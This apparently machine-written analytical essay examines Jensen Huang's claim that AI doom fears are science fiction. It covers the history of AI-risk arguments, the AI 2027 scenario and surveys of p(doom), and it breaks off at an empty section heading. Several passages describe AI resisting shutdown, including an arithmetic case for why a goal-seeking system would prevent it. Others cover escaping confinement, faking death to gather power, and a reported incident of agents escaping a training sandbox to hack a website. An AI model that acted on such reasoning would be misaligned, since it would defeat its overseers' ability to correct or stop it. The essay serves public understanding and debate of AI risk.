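# Jensen Huang on science fiction and the existential risk of AI

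## What Huang said, and when

Jensen Huang is the co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia, the American company whose chips power much of the AI industry. Since late 2025, he has argued in a series of interviews that stories about AI ending the world are "science fiction", that they do harm, and that some of the people who tell them have their own motives for doing so. Several of the field's leading scientists and the heads of some of Nvidia's biggest customers disagree with him.

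Nvidia began by making processors for video games. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, does many simple calculations at once, which suits it to drawing moving pictures and also to training a neural network (adjusting the model over huge amounts of data) and running it afterwards. In a Hoover Institution podcast (2026), Stephen Witt, a journalist who wrote a book about Huang, says that Huang bet heavily on AI when nobody else did. The bet paid off, and Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world by September 2026. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'* (2026) reports that its valuation had reached $5 trillion in 2025. In a conversation that the Milken Institute (2026) hosted in May, Huang told the journalist Becky Quick that GPUs four or five years old were rising in price "faster than good wine". Nvidia supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the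 frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models), so when Huang criticises people who run such labs, he is often criticising his own customers.

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct, or that it will survive but permanently lose the ability to shape its own future. "p(doom)" is an informal term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. Elon Musk has put his at 20%, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put his at 10% to 20%. A "doomer" is someone who thinks such a catastrophe is likely, and the term is usually dismissive.

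Huang uses the word, and the idea behind it, loosely. He often treats warnings about the end of humanity and about the loss of half of all entry-level jobs as the same kind of talk, though they are separate predictions. An economist can expect AI to cause mass unemployment without expecting it to cause human extinction. Huang often offers evidence that AI creates jobs, but that evidence has very little bearing on the risk of extinction.

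### The remark and its June reprint

Many readers met the best-known version of Huang's complaint in *Quote of the day by Nvidia CEO, Jensen Huang*, which the technology news site TechRadar published on 6 June 2026. Huang had said it on No Priors, a technology podcast hosted by Sarah Guo and Elad Gil, in the episode *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics, and Refuting the "AI Bubble" Narrative*, published on 8 January 2026. The three exchange Hanukkah and Christmas greetings at the start, so the recording probably dates from December 2025. TechRadar put the quote under a photograph of Huang at a Milken Institute event, so a reader could easily think he had said it in spring 2026.

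TechRadar's headline also describes the remark as being about "quantifying the existential risks posed by AI". But Huang was talking about a "doomer narrative", and he mentioned no one's probability estimate in that part of the conversation. The error matters because the complaint that nobody can put a scientific number on the risk is a separate argument with its own merits, and Huang did not make it until September.

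TechRadar makes a subtler change in its summary, writing that Huang thinks the fears are far too influenced by twentieth-century science fiction. On the podcast he called the warnings a "science fiction narrative" and said he appreciated that many people had grown up enjoying the genre. This could be a claim that people fear AI because of the stories they read, or only an insult meaning that the warnings sound far-fetched. TechRadar chose the first reading, which is a natural one, but Huang never spelled it out.

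TechRadar then contrasts Huang with the signers of a 2023 open letter on extinction, naming Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Bill Gates among them, but this confuses two documents. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the extinction statement on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence calls for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Gates signed it, as did Hinton, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Musk was not among the signers when the Center released it. Two months earlier, he had signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called on labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Altman did not sign that letter. The extinction statement proposes no policy, and Altman's choices show that a person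 can accept its warning and refuse the pause. Huang tends to overlook this position when he talks about "doomers" as a single camp.

### What came before and after it

Huang made his famous remarks in a discussion of open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and adapt. He had been urging policymakers not to damage it. Guo put the opposing view that one model may do everything, and that America should not give such a crown jewel away. Huang replied with his own term, "God AI", for a single system that masters human language, genomes, molecules, proteins and physics "all supremely well". He supposed it might arrive someday, on "biblical scales", but Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth* (2026) quotes him as seeing no researchers with "any reasonable ability to create god AI". Meanwhile, he said, every industry needs ordinary AI next week. He added that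 if people took seriously the idea of one company or country owning God AI, they might as well stop everything, including governments, because such a system could work around any policy.

Huang called that idea "unhelpful" and "too extreme". He was therefore already making his complaint a couple of minutes before the remarks that made the headlines, but about a different target, a story about who will own AI. "God AI" also refers to breadth, meaning how many kinds of data one system can handle. Huang did not address the separate question of whether people could correct or stop a system that was merely very good at, say, programming and persuasion.

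Huang brought up the end of the world himself; no one had asked him about extinction. Gil had observed that 2025 was a year of "extremes" and given three examples, none of them about extinction: nobody will ever work again, God AI will solve every problem, and open source must end. Huang began his reply with "Extremely hurtful, frankly," and said that "very well-respected people" had done a lot of damage by painting a "doomer narrative, end of the world narrative, science fiction narrative". He said this was not helpful to people, the industry, society or governments.

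Zuhair's *NVIDIA's CEO Says You Shouldn't Talk Bad About AI* prints a longer extract than most outlets did, in which Huang goes straight on to government officials who know little about the technology. When "PhDs of this and CEOs of that" describe dystopias to these officials, he said, one has to ask what they intend, and whether they want regulations that would "suffocate startups". Gil asked whether he meant regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to serve itself instead of the public. Huang said he could not guess what these people had in mind, but within a few sentences he called their intentions "deeply conflicted", saying that they are chief executives and "obviously they're advocating for themselves". He named nobody, though TechSpot and Zuhair both took him to mean Amodei.

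Huang then turned to safety, where he offered something more like an argument. He recalled that two years earlier people had wanted to slow the industry down. It sped up instead, and he credited that speed with improving the products, saying that the models now reason, look things up and make up fewer facts. The first part of safety, he said, is that a product performs as advertised. With a car, people should worry first about whether it works, and only later about whether someone will use it as a missile. He added that as AI becomes cheap, millions of AI systems will be able to monitor any one of them.

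About half an hour later, Huang took some of it back. He said it was "too simplistic" to treat everything the doomers say as irrelevant, and that "a lot of very sensible things are being said". He objected to the balance, and argued that when 90% of the messaging is about doom (he gave no source for the figure), people shy away from the investments that would make AI safer. PC Gamer put the concession near the top of its article, but TechRadar's column leaves it out. Anyone who knows only the June version will think Huang's January position was cruder than it was.

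### How the position hardened

Huang had quarrelled with particular forecasts before the podcast, and over 2026 he widened the quarrel.

- June 2025: After Amodei predicted that AI could wipe out about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, Huang, as TechSpot recounts, said he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei said.
- Late 2025: On Joe Rogan's podcast, TechSpot reported, Huang gave no direct answer when Rogan raised Musk's 20% chance that AI destroys humanity, but he expected a much gentler transition than the prophets of doom do.
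- 8 January 2026: On No Priors he called the doomer narrative "not helpful".
- Late April 2026: Speaking to the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, he called it "ridiculous" to scare people with an existential threat, and said some chief executives acquire a "God complex", according to Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*.
- July 2026: "Complete nonsense" was his verdict on the end of humanity in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), where he also asked Washington to stop letting "science fiction" influence policy.
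- Early September 2026: At a G20 event he urged governments to regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" and leave "hypothetical, theoretical harm" alone, as Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, relates.
- About 14 September 2026: President Trump telephoned him on stage at the All-In Summit to call fear of AI a hoax. Huang did not adopt the word, and said companies that felt out of control should pause or pace their work.
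- 18 to 20 September 2026: He told CBS News, which aired an excerpt before the full interview, that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030.
- 23 September 2026: On Ezra Klein's podcast he said Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science" and the doomers' track record "literally horrible".
- 24 September 2026: Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*, reported the word in that title as Huang's own description of existential fears.
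- 14 October 2026: In London he told Fortune that the technology was "completely in our control", and that people who believe it will end civilisation "really ought to stop working on it". The interview is in Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants 'no incidents' of AI cybersecurity*.

Huang's tone clearly changed, but it is harder to tell how far his position did. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) argues that he reversed himself, first wanting labs to slow down if they felt out of control, then wanting them to go as fast as possible. That reading does not hold up well. Axios covered the All-In telephone call on 14 September, so the two statements were days apart, not weeks as the headline suggests. Dina was also working from the CBS excerpt. In the full interview, described in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026), Huang said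 the industry should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should", and called concerns about AI safety legitimate. Three days after the broadcast, he repeated the condition, telling Klein that a lab that cannot control its models should not ship them. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) notes that he also supported auditors. On 28 September Nvidia released software for confining and monitoring AI agents, and in its press release Huang said society would get the benefit of AI only "if we solve AI safety".

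His estimate of the danger did harden. In late 2025 he would not answer a question about a 20% risk, and ten months later he put the risk at zero. That zero applied only to the period up to 2030, however, and "not by 2030" is a much weaker claim than "never". Some of the people he was answering had themselves talked about 2030. His undated dismissals, "complete nonsense" in July and "completely in our control" in October, go further than the number, and he would need to defend them against someone who expects the trouble in 2040.

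His view of the people who give the warnings changed less steadily. In January he called their intentions "deeply conflicted". In April, by Ma's account, he granted that they were trying to be helpful but said the effort would backfire. In September he said on CBS that they "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though in the same answer he said he did not know what their motives were. Gil had asked in January, before Huang mentioned doomers, why anyone would work to advance a technology while expecting it to end in disaster. Huang's October remark rests on the same question, and his answer is that such people should either stop or admit they do not believe it. People at the labs have often given another answer, which may seem self-serving but can be sincere: somebody will build the technology anyway, and it had better be somebody careful.

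Huang was also responding to events. Warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic had grown louder by September, and *黄仁勋：AI"末日论"太过火*, 董's Chinese account of the Klein interview, presents the conversation as a reply to them. That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from the closed environment where they were training and hacked into the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An interviewer in January could ask about science fiction, but by autumn Huang had an actual incident to explain, and he described it as a failure of containment that better engineering would have prevented.

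### The argument in six claims

Huang has never set his case out in order. Pieced together from the interviews, it comes to six claims.

1. The fear comes from fiction. People who expect AI to end the world have mistaken a familiar plot for a forecast. This is the causal reading of the January remark, and stronger than anything Huang said outright.
2. Its numbers are unscientific. No research stands behind an estimate such as Hinton's. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he told Klein, in a line that Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, quotes. Hinton, as Scribner points out, had himself called such figures a "wild guess" the month before.
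3. Safety is engineering. Developers can keep AI under control as they keep other products under control, by testing it, isolating it and watching it. Huang's comparison in October was with web browsers, which became safer once they ran each website sealed off from the rest of the computer.
4. Earlier alarms were wrong. His favourite case is Hinton's forecast that AI would leave radiologists without work. The number of radiologists rose.
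5. Alarm does harm. It frightens investors away from work that would make AI safer, students away from university or from software engineering, and governments into bad rules.
6. Those who raise the alarm have motives. They want regulation that hampers competitors or, as Huang put it on CBS, "to be relieved of the laws we do have".

Huang tends to combine these claims, though they address different questions. Only the one about engineering bears directly on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. If it is true, the risk is small, or competent people can at least make it small. A fear that someone got from a novel may still be correct, as may a warning from a company that stands to gain by it. The origin of a belief is only a reason to check it. The complaints about numbers and past forecasts are reasons to distrust predictions, including Huang's own. The claim about harm could be right even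 if the danger is real, in which case the harm done by warnings must be weighed against whatever they might prevent.

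## Whether the fear of AI comes from science fiction

Science fiction about dangerous AI is older than the scientific warnings, which fits the idea that people got their fear from the stories. But if they had, the warnings should also depend on the stories, and they don't, although parts of the warnings are weaker than the people who give them tend to admit.

Huang criticizes theorists as well as storytellers. In July 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang calls fear of mass job losses* (2026), he suggested that people who speculate about machine consciousness or the "singularity" often do so to seem intellectually superior. The singularity is a supposed point at which machines smarter than people design machines smarter still. Both novelists and mathematicians wrote about such machines, and they read one another's work.

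### Novelists and mathematicians

The English writer Samuel Butler made the earliest well-known argument that machines would supplant people in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in a Christchurch, New Zealand, newspaper on 13 June 1863. He applied Darwin's theory of evolution to machinery and concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". People would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. The machines would treat them kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their young. Butler ends by calling for "war to the death" against every machine. The letter is a satire, with a footnote that solemnly classes the knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe as a rudimentary organ. Butler later reworked the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). He did not predict extinction, but people kept like domestic animals would have lost control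 of their future, which meets the usual definition of an existential catastrophe.

The theme of extinction began with *R.U.R.*, the 1921 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot", in which robots kill everyone except one man. Isaac Asimov, who disliked such plots, gave his robots built-in laws against harming people, then based many of his plots on those laws working out badly. Similarly, in Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines must guard people from harm, so they interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Wilks (2019) describes HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001* and Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, as "malign". In Clarke's novel, though, HAL's trouble begins with conflicting orders to be truthful with the crew and to hide the mission's purpose from them,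 and HAL turns to murder when it faces disconnection.

One of the first scientific warnings about AI cites a novel. In a 1951 talk, Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect them to take control in the way Butler's *Erewhon* describes. Historians disagree about how seriously he meant it. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called such passages "comic-strip stuff", which is close to Huang's view of later warnings about AI.

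Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), took the danger seriously. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) complained that people "pooh-poohed" it because they assumed that a machine can do only what its maker put into it. His counterexample was a program that learned checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the person who had programmed it. If a machine also acts faster than its operators can follow, he reasoned, they may learn too late that they should have switched it off. He concluded that they should check beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want. Wiener illustrated this with "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" and "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story about wishes that come true in dreadful ways, but his argument doesn't depend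 on either story. He also gave the example of a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible, which bankrupts its owner with bottles nobody will buy.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the idea of runaway improvement. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design a better machine, which could then design a still better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and the philosopher David Chalmers credits him with the basic argument in *The Singularity*. Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But he added the condition that it be docile enough to tell people how to control it, and found it odd that hardly anyone outside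 science fiction raised the point. "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously," he wrote. The blog post *Good 1964*, on flyingpenguin, discusses this passage.

Vernor Vinge was both a mathematician and a science fiction novelist. His 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* drew on Good and on a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, and it popularized the word "singularity". Vinge argued that confining a superintelligence would not work. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Within a few years of their own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free.

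The best evidence for Huang's suspicion is a timeline of ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, compiled by someone on the other side of the debate, Luke Muehlhauser, in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (writing as lukeprog, 2012). Several of the ideas appear first in fiction. Williamson's obedient machines came 13 years before Wiener's bottle factory. In the 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1*, a program fakes its own death to gather power in secret, decades before philosophers named that manoeuvre. However, Good described the intelligence explosion in a 1959 paper, and the timeline lists no earlier story about it. The method also favours fiction, because writers have published thousands of stories about machines, and anyone who looks back from a modern worry will probably find a matching plot.

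### The argument without a story

Stripped of robots and spaceships, the modern argument has four steps.

1. Companies are building AI systems that pursue goals, choosing one action after another to bring about a result.
2. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, and hard to check which goal a system has actually learned.
3. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, and few can be reached after a shutdown. A capable system therefore has a reason to acquire resources and stay switched on, whatever its goal.
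4. People may be unable to correct a system that is more capable than they are. If its goal is wrong, the error could become permanent.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out much the same chain of reasoning but adds Good's intelligence explosion. The explosion would bring the danger on faster, but the argument works with any route to systems that outmatch the people overseeing them.

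Some sceptics say that a model trained to do what people ask has no source of dangerous impulses, any more than a robot vacuum cleaner has. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei attributes this view to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of today's neural networks. Amodei answers that training is closer to growing something than to building it, and that models have picked up behaviour nobody intended. The argument that AI could be dangerous needs only a system that keeps selecting actions that lead to some result, whether or not it wants anything in the way people do. Companies now sell such systems because customers want long tasks done without supervision.

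The difficulty of specifying goals is the old problem of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. Language models have weakened this part of the case because they usually grasp what a person means, including much that the person leaves out. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, goes further and does not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. But it is possible to understand a value without acting on it, as con artists do. The remaining dispute is over whether training reliably makes a system care about human values as well as understand them, and whether anyone could tell if it had not.

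The claim about shutdown sounds the most like a film, but it rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose a system gains a value V by finishing its task, there is a probability p that someone will switch it off first, and preventing the shutdown would reduce that value by c. The system does better by preventing the shutdown whenever p × V is greater than c. This holds for any task, so a system that makes bottles has the same incentive as one that cures diseases. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. The claim assumes that the system plans ahead, gives the outcome more weight than obedience, and has some means of preventing the shutdown. Developers can try to make any of these assumptions false, for instance by training a system to value accepting a shutdown.

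Amodei criticizes the same step from inside the industry, calling it "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" that some people mistake for proof. In his view, it assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, while real models absorb a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from. This is a good objection to the claim that AI will inevitably seek power, but a weaker one to the claim that it might, since many humanlike characters seek power too.

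Most popular dismissals target the last step of the argument. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that people would notice a murderous AI and turn the computers off. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised against building one. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would preserve humanity because it would depend on people for power and chips, as people depend on plants for oxygen. Butler had made the same point in an 1863 satire, but said it held only until machines could reproduce by themselves. Rejecting ideas because they began in satire would therefore mean rejecting this reassurance too.

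Swoboda and colleagues call this family of replies the "checkpoints" argument, because it assumes that humanity will pass several points at which it can still stop. They think the checkpoints before a superintelligence exists are more promising than the later ones. Even the early ones require people to recognise a dangerous system in time and then agree to stop, and they note that no lab joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for that institute.

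Their case against the late checkpoints is weaker than it looks. They describe a superintelligence that makes money on financial markets, copies itself across networks and threatens anyone who tries to turn it off. No one has evidence for these particulars, which follow from defining a superintelligence as better than people at nearly everything. That definition makes the conclusion almost automatic. A more modest version of the argument is sound. A beginner at chess can be confident of losing to a grandmaster without predicting a single move, and people can likewise doubt that they would outwit a far more capable system without knowing what it would do. But this reasoning depends on a large gap in ability, and Huang disputes that such a gap will ever open when he calls "God AI" a matter for "biblical scales".

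AI could also cause a catastrophe without having any goals of its own, if people used it to make weapons. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers used an AI system meant for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Amodei recalls Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 14 people with nerve gas in 1995 and also tried and failed to make anthrax and Ebola weapons. He fears that AI could supply the expertise the cult lacked, a worry that seems to come from real events rather than science fiction.

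### What an idea's origin can prove

Swoboda and colleagues test three arguments for dismissing the risk: that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, that the real danger is human weakness, and that there will be time to intervene. They do not examine the science-fiction charge, but their method of writing out every premise works on Huang's version of it too. One premise would be that the fear of AI began in fiction, and another that fears which begin in fiction are mistaken. The conclusion that the fear of AI is mistaken follows only from the two premises together.

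A fear can come from science fiction and still be well founded. Philosophers call judging whether a belief is true by where it came from the genetic fallacy. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction the following year. He later said he kept his patent secret because Wells had shown him what a chain reaction might mean. Wells also wrote about an invasion from Mars, and the Martians turned out not to be real. The fact that a novelist imagined a danger therefore doesn't show whether it is real.

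A fair version of Huang's argument would be that a fear deserves no weight if it rests *only* on fiction. This may well apply to many people who have seen *The Terminator* and never read a paper on the subject, but not to Wiener, who had the checkers program, or to anyone who accepts the four steps on their merits. Even with this version, the reader still has to judge those steps, and the dispute should have been about them from the start.

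The origin of the fear does matter in one way, because people often cite the number of distinguished scientists who are worried as evidence in itself. That number is informative only to the extent that the scientists reached their views independently. If many of them grew up on the same novels, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The same is true of the optimists, who may have grown up on novels in which technology saves everyone.

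### How stories mislead

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading writer on AI risk, made a better version of Huang's complaint in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, published in October 2007. He has argued for more than two decades that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, and he was tired of hearing about *The Terminator* whenever he tried to introduce the subject.

Yudkowsky's main point is that a story is not a forecast, even when its author is well informed, because a novelist has to choose one outcome while a forecaster can spread probability over many. He parodied a story that doesn't choose, in which the hero creeps through an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. Each choice makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true, because a series of events can never be more probable than its least probable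 event. If a plot has ten independent details and each is 90% likely, the chance that all ten occur is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With twenty details it is about 12%.

But people tend to find an event more likely when it comes with a plausible story. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave a higher probability, though its scenario included the break that the first group was asked about. The invasion provided a reason for the break, which made it easier to picture. People also tend to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind, a habit that psychologists call the availability heuristic, and films are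 among the easiest examples to recall.

Yudkowsky thought that viewers treat a film as a historical case, as if the events had happened on some other planet, and not as prophecy. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. He had caught himself treating fiction this way. When someone cited a character in one of Vinge's novels to show that linking brains to computers would not make people much smarter, Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then remembered that the character did not exist.

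Yudkowsky also argues that a person who asks whether AI will imprison humanity as in *The Matrix* has picked one possibility from an enormous number without any evidence for picking it. He measures the evidence needed in bits, each of which doubles the odds of an idea. By his estimate, a scenario as specific as *The Matrix* needs about 98 bits before it merits discussion, and a handful more would make it nearly certain, so almost all the evidence is needed just to justify raising the question. *Seq Rerun The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a summary arguing that a collection of plots is a poor sample of the world because authors invent and select plots to make good fiction.

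Fiction can make people too relaxed about AI as well as too alarmed. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. Such a film would be dull, so screenwriters have the heroes fight an enemy army they have a chance of beating. Someone who learned about AI from films might therefore expect to see the danger coming and to win. Yudkowsky also observed that forcing everyone to begin by refuting *The Terminator* would be one of the best ways to corrupt the debate. Calling a warning "science fiction" has much the same effect, whether or not Huang intends it.

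The Singularity Institute, the research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, called the popular idea of a resentful "robot rebellion" "the stuff of science fiction," the same phrase Huang used. It saw the danger in indifference, because an AI with no malice might still use the scarce resources people need to live for something else.

### Amodei's concession

Amodei made a similar complaint in an essay published on 26 January 2026, 18 days after the podcast in which Huang complained of a "science fiction narrative". He wrote that when public worry peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent. They used "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought this had made a backlash inevitable. If TechSpot and Zuhair are right that Huang had Amodei in mind, Amodei was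 criticising the same style of warning that Huang attributed to him.

They draw opposite conclusions. Amodei argues that the danger is closer than it was in 2023 and should be described soberly. He concedes that AI may advance more slowly than he expects, that the risks may never materialise, and that disaster is neither inevitable nor even probable "from first principles". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommends the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

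The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei was using "doomerism" as a slur to look like the sensible middle. The objection has some force, because Amodei names no one and defines doomerism partly as a belief that doom is inevitable and partly as a "quasi-religious" way of thinking. That lets him criticize people who hold the pessimistic argument for their tone, as Huang does when he says "science fiction".

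Amodei replaces the argument he rejects with a looser one. He argues that AI models behave strangely for many reasons, that some of this behaviour will be coherent, persistent and destructive, and that it could threaten everyone as models grow more powerful. "We don't need a specific narrow story for how it happens," he writes. He is right that this is more probable than any particular plot, since each added detail makes a story less likely. It is also harder to test, because almost any misbehaviour could count in its favour and it gives little idea of what would count against it.

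Dario Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology" also draws on stories. It opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, and the section on AI escaping control takes its title from HAL's line "I'm sorry, Dave". Amodei asks readers to picture a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", 50 million strong and each more capable than a Nobel laureate. He suggests that a model could go wrong by deciding it is inside a video game whose goal is to defeat all the other players, and a footnote points to the novel *Ender's Game*. These are illustrations, as the fairy tales were for Wiener, but a reader who already suspects that the whole subject comes from novels could cite them as evidence.

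### Whether "AI 2027" is fiction

Other writers have written detailed scenarios. The best known is "AI 2027", which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take over AI research, and it has two endings. In one, the company races on and the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and humans keep control, though very few of them hold power.

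AI 2027 is written as fiction, with an invented company and a single line of events up to the point where the story branches. It is also a forecast, because it gives dates for developments that anyone can check, and separate research explains how the timing was estimated. Its writers did not expect the whole story to come true. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI to arrive, but their median estimates were later. Reading the scenario as a prediction that humanity will die in 2030 is the mistake Yudkowsky described, and so is thinking that one wrong detail refutes it.

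Yudkowsky has used fiction himself. The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, is a story about an invented AI called Sable that destroys humanity. One coherent story is a fair answer to someone who says they cannot imagine how this would happen, but it cannot show that the outcome is likely. Readers who finish the book more frightened should ask which of its arguments persuaded them.

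"AI 2027" makes most sense as a planning exercise, and its authors ran war games while preparing it. Wiener wrote in 1960 that no one could train a machine on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. The training would have to come from a war game, and if the rules for winning did not match what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points while the country was destroyed. A scenario can help a government work out whom it would call, and what it could still switch off, if a lab lost control of its systems. But the authors chose the rules, so the government should repeat the exercise with different ones.

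## How the probability of AI catastrophe is estimated

A scenario like "AI 2027" describes how a catastrophe could happen, but a government also needs to know roughly how likely one is. Estimates come from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting tournaments, and individuals who simply name a figure. They range from almost 0 to almost 100 percent. The individual figures get most of the attention, though they are usually based on the least work.

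An estimate of p(doom), the probability of AI catastrophe, means little without a defined event and a deadline. Some people give the chance that AI kills everyone, while others include a takeover that leaves most people alive. Some estimates cover the period to 2030, others the period to 2100, and many have no stated deadline. Part of the disagreement about p(doom) therefore comes from people answering different questions.

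### Surveys of AI researchers

The commonly quoted figure of 5% comes from a survey that Katja Grace led for the research group AI Impacts in October 2023. Her team wrote to everyone they could contact who had published in one of six leading venues for AI research, about 20,000 people, and received 2,778 replies. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

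Each respondent saw one of three versions of the main question, chosen at random. In the general version, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 researchers who answered it. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. The researchers disagreed widely, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%.

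In the other two versions, researchers asked only about the next 100 years also gave a median of 5%, but those asked only about catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI gave a median of 10%. Losing control is just one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways put together. Different people answered each version, so the inconsistency was in the group's answers and not in any one person's. Suggesting a cause apparently doubled the median. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made the same mistake in 1982, when the mention of an invasion of Poland made a diplomatic break easier to picture.

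Only 15% of the people invited took part, and critics suspect that worried researchers were keener to reply. Grace gives several reasons to doubt that this matters much in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5%, so campaigners cannot have produced the result.

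The survey is good evidence of what AI researchers believe, but it is a much weaker guide to what AI will do. If respondents who have hardly considered the question give the same answer as everyone else, it is unclear what expertise the answer draws on. Knowing how to train a neural network may help someone judge how fast AI will improve, but it is less obviously useful for judging whether governments would respond in time.

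Some respondents may also have written 5% when they meant something far smaller. In a separate experiment, the organisers of a forecasting tournament showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that somebody who believes the risk is one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a reasonable defence of the median, but there is still reason to be cautious about precise p(doom) figures when the way a question is asked can change the answer so much.

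Grace also concedes that nobody knows exactly what the respondents had in mind. Some of their written comments were about disasters short of extinction, so "AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction" overstates the finding. The preprint of the same paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) has a better summary of how widespread the concern is. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

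A self-selected group can give a very different estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, who answered a slightly altered version of the general question before the event began. Most of them presumably came because the subject already worried them.

More recent surveys show concern among researchers but do not always include a probability of catastrophe. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. However, a researcher could want a slowdown because of cyberattacks or lost jobs and still think extinction very unlikely.

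Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. More expensive models tended to give higher figures. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by the models' training. The answers therefore shouldn't be counted as the opinions of 241 more experts. A chatbot's p(doom) is probably a summary of human guesses that leaves out most of the disagreement among them.

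### Forecasting tournaments

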